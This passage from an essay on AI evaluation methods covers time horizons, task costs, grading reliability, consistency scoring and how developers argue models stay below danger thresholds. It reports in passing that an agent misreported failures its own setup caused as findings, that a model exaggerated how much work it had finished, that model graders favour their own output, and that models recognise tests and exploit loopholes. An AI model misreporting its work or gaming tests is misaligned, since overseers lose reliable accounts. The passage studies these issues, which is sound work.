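The main expense is finding out how long such tasks take people. Timing two people on each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours requires 3,200 hours of specialist work, or 80 weeks for one person working full time. This would probably cost more than a million dollars, compared with about $100,000 for GPQA's whole budget. The actual total would be higher, because some attempts fail and METR uses only successful ones to set a task's length. If a third of the attempts failed after 32 hours, the evaluator would need 150 attempts,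 or 4,800 hours, to get 100 successes.

Writing the tasks is easier than it sounds. One contributor to METR's suite recalls making a 20-hour task in less than 20 hours. Most of the work went into converting it to the required format and finding someone to try it.

The 3,200 hours of work needn't take 80 weeks, because many people can do the timing at once. But evaluators still have to write the tasks, fix them, recruit specialists and wait for the results, and models improve in the meantime. Kinniment and colleagues found that the best public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours in November 2026, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. On a logistic curve with β at 1, a model with a 27-hour horizon passes 46% of 32-hour tasks. At that rate, the best horizon would reach about 86 hours after six months and 272 hours after a year. The top score on a test of 32-hour tasks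 would therefore start at 73% if the test took six months to build, and 89% if it took a year.

These forecasts assume that the trend continues, which it may not. They still show why evaluators should choose task lengths to suit the models expected when the test is ready, rather than those available when work begins. In this example, if a test takes a year to build, its tasks would need to be about ten times as long as tasks chosen for the models at the start to be equally hard for the models at the end.

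Evaluators can save money by asking experts to estimate task lengths instead of timing people, as METR did for most of its longest tasks. But these estimates are less accurate, and accuracy matters most for the tasks near a model's limit.

### Problems nobody has solved

An unsolved problem needs no human baseline and has no known answer that could leak. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath: Open Problems* tests AI systems on unsolved mathematical problems, and First Proof tests them on problems from mathematicians' own research.

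Grading depends on the kind of problem. If the problem asks for an object with stated properties, such as a network with a certain pattern of connections, a program can check a proposed answer in seconds, even though no answer was known before. If the problem asks for a proof in ordinary mathematical prose, a specialist has to read it. If the proof is written in the formal language Lean, a computer can check that it is correct, and a person only has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem.

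OpenAI ran by far the largest trial of this kind. On 6 October 2026 it posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, which had solved or made progress on 372 problems. Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* says the model had tried about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. The Xena Project, which promotes computer-checked mathematics, found that about 45% of the papers came with proof code that a computer could check.

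That leaves about 400 manuscripts for people to read. If each takes a specialist ten hours, the total is 4,000 hours, more than the human baselines for fifty 32-hour tasks. An open-problem test avoids the work of timing people but may require a similar amount of work to check the results. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after posting them because of a sign error, according to the site Retraction Watch. Three in 722 is 0.4%, which is a minimum for the error rate among the unchecked papers because it counts only errors that someone noticed within a day.

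The model solved or made progress on 372 of the 4,000 problems, or about 9%. It mostly had one prompt per problem, so this figure is a lower bound on what it could do with more attempts. More importantly, the rate depends on which problems were on the list, and would have been lower with harder ones. There is no human success rate to compare it with, because no one had solved any of the problems.

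The figure is therefore little use for comparing models. Suppose an equally capable second model tries the same list a month later. It can read the published solutions to the 372 problems, so they no longer test its ability. The first model couldn't solve the other 3,600 or so. If the two models have similar strengths, the second will solve few of these and seem much weaker.

Evaluators can measure progress between older and newer models by giving them the same new batch of problems at the same time, before any solutions appear. Each batch supports only one such comparison, so evaluators need a steady supply of problems of similar difficulty, but nobody can measure the difficulty of an unsolved problem.

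For the same reason, failures on open problems are weak evidence of a model's limit. A model may fail because the problem needs slightly more skill than it has, or because no person or machine will be able to solve it for decades. Successes are much more informative, since they show that the model can do something no human had done. Open problems are among the best tests for showing that a model has at least a high level of ability, but they are little help to an evaluator who has to argue that a model falls short of some capability threshold.

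### Large programs rebuilt from scratch

Existing software is a source of very large tasks that computers can grade. *MirrorCode* (O'Connell, 2026), from Epoch AI, introduced a benchmark in which a model has to rebuild an entire program without seeing its source code. The evaluator can grade the rebuilt program by giving it and the original the same input and comparing their outputs.

ProgramBench, which Meta released in May 2026, works on the same principle. Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted* describes its procedure. The agent gets a program that it can run but not read, and the program's user documentation. It has no internet access and can take up to a thousand steps over six hours. The documentation leaves out much of the program's behaviour, so the agent has to try inputs, guess the rule behind the results, write code and compare its output with the original's. Four leading agents spent 23%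 to 34% of their actions trying out the original. The 200 programs range from small utilities to the database SQLite and the video tool FFmpeg, so the set should include tasks that weak models can do as well as some that are too hard for strong ones.

ProgramBench counts a task as solved only if the new program passes every test. A program that passes 990 of 1,000 tests therefore counts as a failure, even though most users might never notice the difference. Scoring by the share of tests passed gives credit for partial work but can be too lenient. A hundred tests may all check the same simple option, so an agent that gets the simple parts right can score well while missing the parts that make the program useful.

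Vetto built its own set of 50 tasks partly to remove duplicate tests and to make cheating harder. An agent that copied the original program, or secretly called it from its own, would pass every test.

These programs are also public, so models may have seen their code in training. Vetto argues that a model that has read the code can't necessarily reproduce it from the program's behaviour alone. That is plausible for a large and obscure program, but models have reproduced fixes from SWE-bench nearly word for word, and SQLite is far better known than most of those fixes. An evaluator could measure the effect by adding private programs of similar size and comparing the results.

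Rebuilding a program also tests a narrower skill than developing one, because the original already defines what the software should do. A high score shows that a model can keep a very large piece of work consistent over many hours, but not that it could have designed the program.

### Unfamiliar games and refreshed questions

ARC-AGI-3 makes tasks difficult without making them long or specialised. It puts an agent into small interactive games without explaining the rules or the goal, so the agent has to work out both by trying things. Ordinary people can play these games, which makes human baselines much cheaper to collect than for a task that takes a week of programming. An evaluator can also count an agent's actions to distinguish one that has understood the rules from one that found the solution only after trying everything else.

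The games stay difficult only while they are unfamiliar. A developer can generate thousands of similar games and train a model on them, much as Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4.5 on public puzzles from the first ARC-AGI. The hidden games therefore have to differ from the public ones in their rules, not just their layout. Even then, a model may score low because it has trouble reading the screen or keeping track of earlier moves, and evaluators have to read the traces to tell these problems from a failure to learn.

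Other test makers replace their questions on a schedule. LiveBench does this, and Humanity's Last Exam has a version called HLE-Rolling that receives corrections and new questions. New questions keep a test hard only if they are harder than the old ones. Horizons are doubling every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year, so a yearly batch of questions at last year's level would be uncontaminated but nearly useless for comparing the best models. LiveBench stagnated even though it replaced its questions.

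### Whether models can write the tests

Having models build tests might save time, and METR tried this in a trial it published in November 2026. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and that its own researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful.

Models are getting better at this. METR rates the designs of newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. The two findings are consistent only if a design can clear METR's bar without being good enough for its staff to want to use it. The scores are also judgements by researchers at one organisation, who are experts in this kind of work and may have strong preferences about it. Matt Putz of METR expects trends to remain difficult to establish on tasks like this, where no program can check the answer.

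Models already do well-defined parts of the work. An agent wrote the tests for ProgramBench by exploring each program with access to its source code. Each test then had to pass on the original program, which removed tests that demanded something the original doesn't do, and fail on a dummy program, which removed tests that anything would pass. Neither check would detect that the agent had repeated the same test many times or ignored an important feature, which is the sort of fault that Vetto set out to correct.

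The contrast with METR's trial suggests that people should decide what to measure, and that models can write large numbers of tests when an independent reference, such as a working program, shows which tests are wrong. No such reference exists for deciding what is worth measuring, and so far people do that better.

Models also struggle to write questions that are hard enough for the best models. A test needs questions that the best models can't answer, but a model that can't answer a question usually can't supply a reliable answer key for it either. Some problems avoid this because they are easy to set and hard to solve. For example, a program can instantly multiply two large prime numbers to create a factoring problem whose answer is already known. But few of the abilities that evaluators care about can be tested this way, and a model that is bad at factoring large numbers may still be very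 good at attacking a computer network.

### A worked design

Suppose an evaluator wants a test that a model twice as able as today's best won't saturate. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* argues that benchmark scores can't show how many times better one model is than another, so "twice as able" here means having twice the time horizon. In this example, today's best model has a horizon of 24 hours, slightly below that of the best public models in November 2026, and its successor has a horizon of 48 hours.

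Tasks that a model passes about half the time give the most information about its time horizon. The information from a task with success probability p is proportional to p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at 50% and about 0.02 at 98%. Claude Opus 4.6 passed 98% of METR's 82 tasks of up to four minutes, and *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* concludes that those tasks added almost no information. By the formula, all 82 together provide about as much information as six tasks at 50%. Even that estimate is generous, because it assumes that the same curve relating success to task length holds from four minutes to many hours.

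The evaluator therefore leaves out short tasks and writes 20 tasks of 24 hours, 20 of 48 hours and 20 of 96 hours. The table shows the average number of these 60 tasks that models of different strengths would fail, using the logistic curve with β at 1 and one attempt per task. The last column gives the approximate 95% interval the evaluator could put around each horizon.

| Model's horizon (hours) | Failures on 24-hour tasks | Failures on 48-hour tasks | Failures on 96-hour tasks | Total failures | 95% interval (hours) |
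|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 10 | 13 | 16 | 39 | 14 to 42 |
| 48 | 7 | 10 | 13 | 30 | 28 to 81 |
| 96 | 4 | 7 | 10 | 21 | 55 to 167 |
| 192 | 2 | 4 | 7 | 13 | 102 to 361 |

The model with twice the original horizon still fails half the tasks, and even the one with eight times the original horizon fails 13. Each interval has a finite upper end because the model fails enough tasks to show roughly where its success rate drops. Sixty 24-hour tasks would be cheaper, but the strongest model in the table would fail only about seven.

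Sixty tasks are barely enough to tell the first two models apart. The expected gap of nine tasks is about 1.8 standard errors, so the evaluator should compare the models task by task or write more tasks. Giving each model more attempts would help less, because repeated attempts at the same task usually end the same way.

The intervals also depend on β. If β is 0.6, roughly its value for Opus 4.6, success falls more gradually as tasks get longer, so each result provides less information about the horizon. The interval for the first model would then run from 10 to 57 hours, and the evaluator would need about two and a half times as many tasks to restore the original precision. In practice, the evaluator doesn't know β in advance and has to estimate it from the same results, which widens the intervals further.

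Timing two people on every task would take 6,720 hours, more than half of them on the 96-hour tasks. At the hourly cost in the earlier estimate, this would cost over two million dollars. The evaluator could time people on half of the longest tasks and use expert estimates for the rest, or replace some of the longest tasks with programs to rebuild, which a computer can grade even if no one has timed them. But the evaluator couldn't place an untimed task on the curve, so its results would show only that the model had failed a large task.

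The longer a test takes to build, the fewer of its tasks the best model will fail at release. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months and the test takes six months to build, the best model available at release will fail about 24 tasks instead of 39. If the test takes a year, the best model will fail about 11.

The evaluator also has to check why the model fails the remaining tasks. If six of the 60 tasks are broken, a model that can do everything else will fail exactly those six. The curve would then show a horizon of several hundred hours, and the evaluator would report an upper limit that came entirely from the broken tasks. Before the evaluator draws any conclusion from a handful of failures, someone who can do each task has to confirm that it is possible.

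## Scoring real work, open-ended work and consistency

Very difficult but solvable tasks are easiest to write when a program can check the result, so most hard tests consist of programming, mathematics or hacking. No program can decide whether a research report picked out the right finding or whether a chart is easy to read. People or other models have to judge such work, and their errors affect the score as much as a faulty answer key would.

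### Why checkable tasks run out first

Developers improve models partly through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever led to success. This requires grading every attempt. A program can grade an attempt in seconds, but a person who needed an hour for each would take about 500 working years to grade a million. Developers can therefore train most heavily on the tasks that evaluators find easiest to grade.

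Epoch AI looked for a recent speed-up in AI progress and found one on three measures, which mostly covered programming and mathematics. It found no speed-up on another benchmark, WeirdML V2, but had too little early data to rule out a change. Epoch AI warns that tasks that are harder to verify may not have seen the same speed-up.

Video games also produce scores automatically. Mantell and Stewart report in *The Epoch Brief* (2026) that in six months the best models went from struggling to beat the strategy game Slay the Spire to winning over 90% of runs at its basic difficulty. At the hardest setting, the best model still won only 20%, against an estimated 85% for top human players. An evaluator can make a game like this harder by changing a setting, but a research assignment is less simple to make harder, and someone still has to read the results.

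### Judging work without an answer key

The simplest method is to ask an expert whether a piece of work meets a stated standard, such as whether an employer would accept it from an employee. But experts disagree about the same work. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026) reviews evidence going back to 1912, when teachers marking identical exams gave scores dozens of points apart. In a British clinical examination for doctors, differences in examiners' strictness changed about one in 25 pass-or-fail results.

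Evaluators can measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which compares how often two graders agree with how often they would agree by chance. Two graders who each pass half the work would agree 50% of the time by chance. If they agree 70% of the time, kappa is (0.70 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50), or 0.4. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement.

A rubric divides the standard into separate items, such as whether the conclusion follows from the data. The score is usually the share of items the work satisfies. The items show where a model lost points, but graders can still disagree. In one study that *Scalable Conversational Assessment* cites, 28 graders of programming assignments used the same rubric and had almost no agreement beyond chance. They were also inconsistent when they regraded the same work. A rubric can give a trivial item as much weight as one that decides whether the work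 is usable.

In a paired comparison, the grader sees the model's work beside a professional's and judges which is better. This can be easier than applying an absolute standard, but it makes a perfect score the wrong target. Suppose two equally good professionals do the same 100 projects, and the grader calls 20 pairs a tie. Each wins 40 and ties 20, so each is "at least as good" as the other 60% of the time. A model as good as they are would also score about 60%.

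Evaluators often save money by using a model as the grader. This can work well if the model only has to compare a short answer with a reference. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) used Gemini 3.1 Pro to grade 58,752 answers to easy questions this way. Claude Fable 5.2 then reviewed the answers marked wrong and flagged only 3% of them as possibly correct. The review didn't cover answers marked correct, so it would have missed any wrong answers that Gemini had accepted.

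A model grader is less trustworthy when it has to judge quality. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that in Epoch AI's tests on its own work, models preferred their own output to better human work. Suppose the human's work is better in 60 of 100 pairs and the model's in 40. If a model grader wrongly prefers the model's work in 18 of the 60 and gets the rest right, it will report a 58% win rate for the model instead of 40%. Comparing more pairs won't fix this, because all the errors favour the model.

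People can estimate this bias by grading a random sample of the same pairs without knowing who produced which. Checking with a second model from a different developer is weaker, since both models may favor the same style of writing. Kelly and colleagues used a second model this way when they sorted wrong answers by cause. Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Carbon agreed on 84% of the answers, with a kappa of 0.81, but the task didn't involve choosing between a model's work and a person's.

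### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Epoch AI began by testing six models on 11 tasks that its staff do regularly. The tasks covered graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. According to Mantell and Stewart, each model had its own workspace and Google account, about as much background information as a new employee, and one attempt at each task without human help.

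*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that graders held AI models to the same standards as human staff. A score of 100% meant that Epoch AI would be willing to automate the task. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led the October results with 65% each, but Epoch AI would have rejected or sent back the work on every task if a person had submitted it.

Some of the mistakes were serious. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It reported these failures as an important finding about the models, although its own setup had caused them. A program that checked only whether the experiment ran and produced a results file would have passed the experiment.

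In November, Hong reported results for six models, including the newer Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. None met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models reached the level of a contractor in analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempts and miss the key findings. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

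An average like this doesn't show how many tasks a model can take over. A model that scored 82% on each of ten tasks would complete none of them to standard, while one that scored 100% on five and 30% on the other five would average 65% but complete half. Hong and colleagues also point out that a model's 65% may come from the easier items, so the score doesn't mean 65% of the work is done.

Epoch AI's choice of tasks also partly explains why no model met the standard on any of them. Hong and colleagues had removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that work. If evaluators keep removing tasks that models can do, only tasks that models fail will remain. A fair account of how much work models can do has to include the tasks they have already passed.

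The gap between the two leading models is uncertain because the test is so small. If November's test also had 11 tasks, and the gap varied between tasks with a standard deviation of 20 points, the standard error of the average gap would be about 6 points, and a 17-point gap would be unlikely to be due to chance. With a standard deviation of 30 points, the standard error would be about 9 points, and the gap could plausibly be due to chance.

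The ranking also depends on which work is tested. GDPx, a benchmark from the research company SemiAnalysis, has 206 tasks in 11 fields, including law, chip design and biology. SemiAnalysis chose fields where it expects the most advanced models to be most valuable, and left out fields such as government and real estate. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first but calls it bad at software engineering. A customer will learn more from results on work like their own than from asking which model is best at "real work".

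### Freelance projects and tasks that need judgement

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on real freelance projects. The score is the share of projects on which graders judge the agent's work at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 at high effort, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

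According to a reader's comment below Hong and colleagues' article, the benchmark has 240 projects in 23 fields. The best score therefore rose from 6 projects to about 99 in 13 months. With 240 projects, a score of 41.3% has a standard error of about 3.2 points. Fable 5.2 leads the next two models by roughly 20 points, about five times the standard error of that difference. The rise since 2025 may reflect better supporting software as well as better models.

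The 2.5% score also shows that graders rarely accepted poor work, because otherwise even the weak agents of 2025 would have scored higher. Graders accepted no more than about 2.5% of inadequate results, at least among results as poor as those agents produced. According to the same comment, 45.6% of the failures were below professional standard and 35.7% were incomplete or malformed. Graders can easily reject a file that won't open, but they may make more mistakes as agents produce polished work with less obvious faults.

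A score of 41.3% may also be closer to human level than it appears. If one professional's work would match or beat another's on about 60% of projects, as in the earlier example, a score of 60% would be human level. Evaluators could measure the real figure by paying a second group of freelancers to do the same projects and having the graders compare the two human versions. Without that comparison, the exact gap between the best model and an average professional is unknown.

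Kinniment and colleagues at METR tested models on work that is harder to check. They asked models to design new evaluations, none of which METR's staff found useful, and to score philosophical arguments. Newsroom America reports that the models also fell short of human performance at scoring the arguments.

Such a test has to use people's judgements as its answers, which limits the score that a model can achieve. Suppose experts judge whether arguments are sound, and each expert is wrong about 10% of the time, independently of the others. Two experts will agree on 82% of the arguments. A model that was always right would agree with any one expert on only 90%, so 90% is the ceiling. A model with 85% agreement would match an expert more often than a second expert did. To an evaluator who doesn't know how often experts agree, a score of 85% would seem to leave clear room for improvement.

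Averaging several experts' judgements raises the ceiling by cancelling some of their individual errors, but it won't correct an error that most of them share. Readers of philosophy also often choose between arguments partly on taste, so there may be no single right answer for a model to find. METR's result is therefore reasonable evidence that models don't yet judge arguments as people do, but weaker evidence that the models' judgements are worse.

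### Requiring every answer to be right

Evaluators can make a nearly solved test useful again without writing harder questions by requiring a model to be right every time. Kelly and colleagues designed Humanity's First Exam for this. It has 544 short questions, one of which asks how many coffee mugs in the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions are grouped into 136 families of four, each with an original question and three variants. A variant might change the names, the order of the clauses or the layout of a picture, but it still requires the same skill.

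Each model answers every question six times. Kelly and colleagues then calculate the chance that four answers drawn at random from the six would all be right. That chance is 1 if all six are right, but one third if five are, because only 5 of the 15 possible sets of four contain no mistake. They multiply the results for a family's four questions to get the family's score, which estimates how often a model would get all 16 answers right, four to each question. A model that makes one mistake in 24 answers therefore gets only a third of the credit for that family.

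How much this lowers a score depends on whether a model's mistakes are random. A model with an independent 97% chance of being right each time will get five answers in a row right 86% of the time and sixteen in a row 61% of the time. A model that always fails the same 3% of families and never fails the others will score 97% however many answers the evaluator requires. The table compares independent errors with the average results of the five best models.

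| What has to be right | Answers required | Score if errors were independent | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 1 | 96.9% | 96.9% |
| Every answer to one question | 4 | 88.0% | 95.5% |
| Every answer to a family of four questions | 16 | 60.0% | 85.8% |

Repeating a question lowered the score by only 1.4 points, because a model usually got the same result each time. Adding the variants lowered it by almost 10 more. If results on the four questions had been independent, the score would have been 83%, close to the actual 86%. An evaluator with a limited budget would therefore learn more from writing variants than from running the same questions again.

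Under the full consistency rule, small gaps between models become much larger. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single answers and 29.4 points behind on whole families. A larger gap helps separate models only if it grows faster than its uncertainty. GPT-6.2 Astra led Gemini 4 Neon by 1.0 point on single answers, or about 0.9 standard errors, treating the two scores as independent. On whole families, it led by 6.6 points, or about 1.8 standard errors. The rule made the gap more than six times as large but only roughly doubled the test's ability to separate the two models.

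Rare faults also lower scores more under this rule. Opus 5.5 refused to answer in 1.6% of attempts, which lowered its score by 4.4 points. A grader that wrongly failed 0.3% of correct answers at random would limit even a perfect model to about 95%. An evaluator therefore has to check the failures even more carefully than usual before trusting a low consistency score.

People don't do these tasks perfectly either, though Kelly and colleagues describe them as elementary. Four people answered each original question, usually in about a minute, and got 90.8% right. That figure overstates human accuracy because the final test kept only questions that at least three of the four had solved. All four were right on 86 of the 136 questions, or 63%. Nobody tested the same people repeatedly, so the models' 86% can't be compared directly with a human score and doesn't show that the models are less reliable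 than people at these tasks overall.

Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had failed at least once, so the questions aren't a random sample of easy tasks. About 73% of the wrong answers came from mistakes in reading images, such as miscounting objects or misjudging an arrow's direction. On the mathematics and symbol-handling families, GPT-6.2 Astra already scores 98.3% under the full rule, so that part of the test is nearly saturated again.

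Consistency scores are most useful to someone who wants to leave a model working without supervision, and less useful for measuring the most a model can do. Each of the five best models got at least one answer right in every family, so the test sets no upper bound on their ability.

### Whether benchmarks run ahead of real ability

Because models score poorly on practical work, some critics argue that benchmarks overstate real ability. Naam found that time horizons based on benchmarks were 33 to 41 times as long as those based on OpenAI's and Google's internal data. He attributes the gap partly to the choice of tasks. Evaluators have needed tasks that a machine can mark as a success or failure, and this leaves out much of the messiness of real work. He also reports that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations from METR's chart predicted.

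In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan see a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They expect the pace of AI's effects to depend more on human and organisational change than on the models' ability. They still call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly.

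Naam acknowledges the objection that some of the companies' tasks in his comparison may have been impossible. This could matter a great deal at an 80% success rate. Suppose a model has a time horizon of four hours, with β at 1, so its 80% horizon is one hour. If 15% of real tasks of every length are impossible, perhaps because the necessary data doesn't exist, the model has to pass 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, which it does only on tasks of up to about 15 minutes. If 19% are impossible, its 80% horizon falls to about three minutes, although its ability hasn't changed.

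Impossible tasks could explain the whole 33-fold gap only if they made up about 17% to 20% of the total, depending on β. Because that range is narrow, they are more likely to explain part of the gap than all of it. Comparing 50% horizons would help settle the question, because impossible tasks affect them much less. In the same example, if 15% of tasks were impossible, the 50% horizon would fall only from four hours to 2.8. If the companies' 50% horizons were also dozens of times shorter than the benchmark-based ones, impossible tasks could not be the main reason.

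They also wouldn't explain slower growth. If the share of impossible tasks and β stay the same, the 80% horizon shrinks by the same factor for every model and still doubles as often as before. Staff might have started giving better models harder tasks, which would hide some of the improvement, or progress on office work may really have been slower. Four months of data isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

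Another objection is that Anthropic's models may be well ahead of those in Naam's data. METR's finding that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed might support this, and Mowshowitz reports that METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI doing AI research. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Naam is right that outsiders can't properly weigh this evidence against the data from OpenAI and Google.

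The rapid rise on the Remote Labor Index is a better reply, because people judge the work and the projects came from paying clients. Epoch AI's results also suggest progress, though less clearly. The leading Claude model scored 65% in October and 82% in November, which would be a large gain if the tasks and grading stayed the same. But GPT-6.2 Astra scored no higher in November than GPT-6 Astra had in October. Models are getting better at some open-ended work, but not with every new version.

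A model can therefore be better than a test can measure at one kind of work and worse than its test scores suggest at another. A research project may involve choosing a question, writing code and interpreting the results. A model could write the code far better than any coding benchmark can show and still misread the results, as GPT-6 Astra did in its pilot experiment. An employer who relied on the coding score would overestimate how well the model could carry out the whole project, and an evaluator who attributed the project's failure to weak programming would underestimate how well it codes.

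Models that do poorly on office work may still be good at hacking, because success at hacking is usually obvious at once and developers can train models on that signal. A plan whose success takes months to confirm is more like the open-ended work that models still do badly. Tests of hacking ability are therefore likely to saturate before tests of long-term planning.

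## Deciding what to conclude when no test sets an upper limit

A developer whose model passes every available test still has to decide whether to release it, and with what safeguards. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have each tied that decision to capability thresholds. A developer could once argue that a model was below a threshold because it failed the relevant tests, but by 2026 the strongest models passed many of those tests.

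### The argument from failed tests

The argument assumes that any model with the dangerous ability would pass the test, so a model that fails despite a serious effort to make it succeed must lack the ability. For example, a developer worried that a model could run a whole AI research project alone might test whether it can make one training program run faster. A model that can't do this can hardly run a whole project by itself.

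If a model passes a test of speeding up one program, the developer can no longer conclude that it is unable to run a project. But the pass doesn't show that the model can run one, because that is much harder. Evaluators often have to use easier tasks because testing the ability directly would be too slow, expensive or dangerous.

Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has the ability being tested, and that a model with the ability would pass the test 95% of the time. When the test is new, models without the ability pass only 5% of the time, so a failure lowers the evaluator's estimate from 20% to about 1%. Once models without the ability have improved enough to pass 90% of the time, a pass raises the estimate only from 20% to 21%. The starting estimate has to come from evidence other than the test.

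Anthropic faced this problem with a test of whether a model could run an online influence campaign. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, it reports that a version without safeguards scored in the range associated with a higher risk tier. It called the result inconclusive because the test seemed saturated and the targets were simulated people. Both objections are reasonable, but the simulated targets would also have made a low score less reassuring.

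The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, warns that pre-release test results don't reliably predict how models behave in practice, and that models increasingly recognise tests and exploit loopholes in them. Dangerous abilities could therefore go unnoticed before release. Even when a model fails a test for such an ability, this makes the failure weaker evidence that the model lacks it.

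### Claude Opus 4.6 and the 16 researchers

Before Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic could use automated tests of AI research to show that its models were below its next threshold, the ability to do all the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, saturated those tests, and the upper limit on METR's estimate of its time horizon was too high to be reassuring. Anthropic instead relied on a survey of 16 of its researchers, who said the model did not meet the threshold.

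These researchers knew the job and had used the model, so their opinion was useful. If they were a random sample of Anthropic's researchers, their 16 answers of "no" would imply, with 95% confidence, that at most about 17% of all its researchers would have said "yes". But the threshold concerns what the model can do, not what researchers believe it can do, and all 16 could have made the same mistake. For example, none of them might have built the tools the model needed to do the job. They also worked for the company that wanted to release the model, which could have biased their answers.

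Anthropic's February 2026 risk report also used a staff survey. In May, METR (2026) judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and that the survey was little evidence of the overall risk. Its objections included the small sample, the coarse questions and their framing. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the report relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal tests and monitoring.

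Anthropic changed its policy that February. *Section 2*, a page of public notes on the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, explains that the new version puts less weight on whether a model has crossed a threshold and more on overall risk. This approach suits cases where tests no longer give clear answers, but it makes the company's decisions harder for outsiders to check.

### Biology: Mythos 5.1 and 5.2

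Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people who have basic technical training make and use known weapons that could cause a catastrophe. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the rare experts a well-resourced team would need to develop new weapons of this kind.

Anthropic no longer tries to show that its strongest models fall below the CB-1 threshold. It says nobody can be fully confident whether a model has crossed it, so it assumes that Mythos 5.1 has and applies the matching safeguards. Anthropic still argues that the model lacks the CB-2 capability. The table shows some of the automated results, with the first three tests relating to CB-1 and the last to CB-2.

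| Test | Score that Anthropic considers notable | Mythos 5.1's result |
|---|---|---|
| Two long virology tasks | Above 0.80 | 0.81 and 0.87 |
| Virology questions with images | 0.221, the expert average | 0.58 |
| Designing DNA that evades safety screening | All criteria met for all 10 pathogens | All criteria met for 1 of 10 |
| Predicting and designing RNA sequences | Above the 75th percentile of 57 people | Exceeded |

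On the RNA test, one of Mythos 5.1's eight attempts beat the best human's prediction score. Anthropic calls success on this test necessary but insufficient for designing new biological sequences, so the result can't establish that the model has reached CB-2 or help rule that out.

Anthropic therefore relied on human judgement. Experts rated the model's help on a scale from 0 (no more than a textbook or simple web search would give) to 4 (the insights of a world-leading expert). The biologists' median rating was 2, and no expert gave a 4. Reviewers found that the model made overoptimistic plans, presented guesses as firm figures and rarely produced new ideas. Anthropic concluded, "with some uncertainty", that the model fell short of CB-2. It was modestly less confident in this conclusion because the reviewers had mostly used an earlier version without safeguards, and it suspects these weaknesses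 were more pronounced in that version.

In another exercise, five biologists, each working with an AI specialist, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. Two teams included a plant-disease specialist and three did not. The teams with a plant-disease specialist scored slightly higher, but graders couldn't reliably tell their plans from the others. The exercise was too small to show much, though this result might suggest that the model supplied most of the missing expertise, which is close to what CB-2 describes. Even if plant-disease expertise made no difference, the two teams that had it would take the top two places by chance one time in ten.

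Anthropic ran similar exercises for Mythos 5.2 in November, and *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results. Of the 16 participants, 13 in one scenario and 14 in the other said they could not have finished within the 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for work done with Claude Opus 5.5. However, no plan had ever scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic again concluded that the model was below CB-2.

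The feasibility score is the best of this evidence because a better model could still score much higher. But it measures only what a team can plan in 16 hours, and a real weapons programme could work for months.

### Automated AI research: Mythos 5.1

Either of two conditions meets Anthropic's current threshold for automated research. One is that its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, probably because AI is automating the research. In practice, Anthropic looks for a sustained doubling of the pace of progress that it can attribute to AI.

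Recent models had beaten the best human results on many of Anthropic's automated research tests, so the company didn't run those tests on Mythos 5.1. Its main evidence that the model couldn't replace its researchers came from staff who had used the model extensively and still found many faults. The model often stated guesses as facts, exaggerated how much it had finished, and ignored important instructions.

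Anthropic also has an internal test, CoBench, that Mythos 5.1 could still fail. It gives a model a past copy of the company's code, logs and messages, and asks for the cause of a problem that engineers later solved. Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its researchers would score at least 85%, and Mythos 5.1 scored less. Anthropic can therefore again cite a failed test as evidence that the model lacks this ability, but it chose the 85% threshold itself and a model grades the answers. Mythos 5.1 also tended to run shorter investigations than Opus 5, although Anthropic doubts that this changed its score much.

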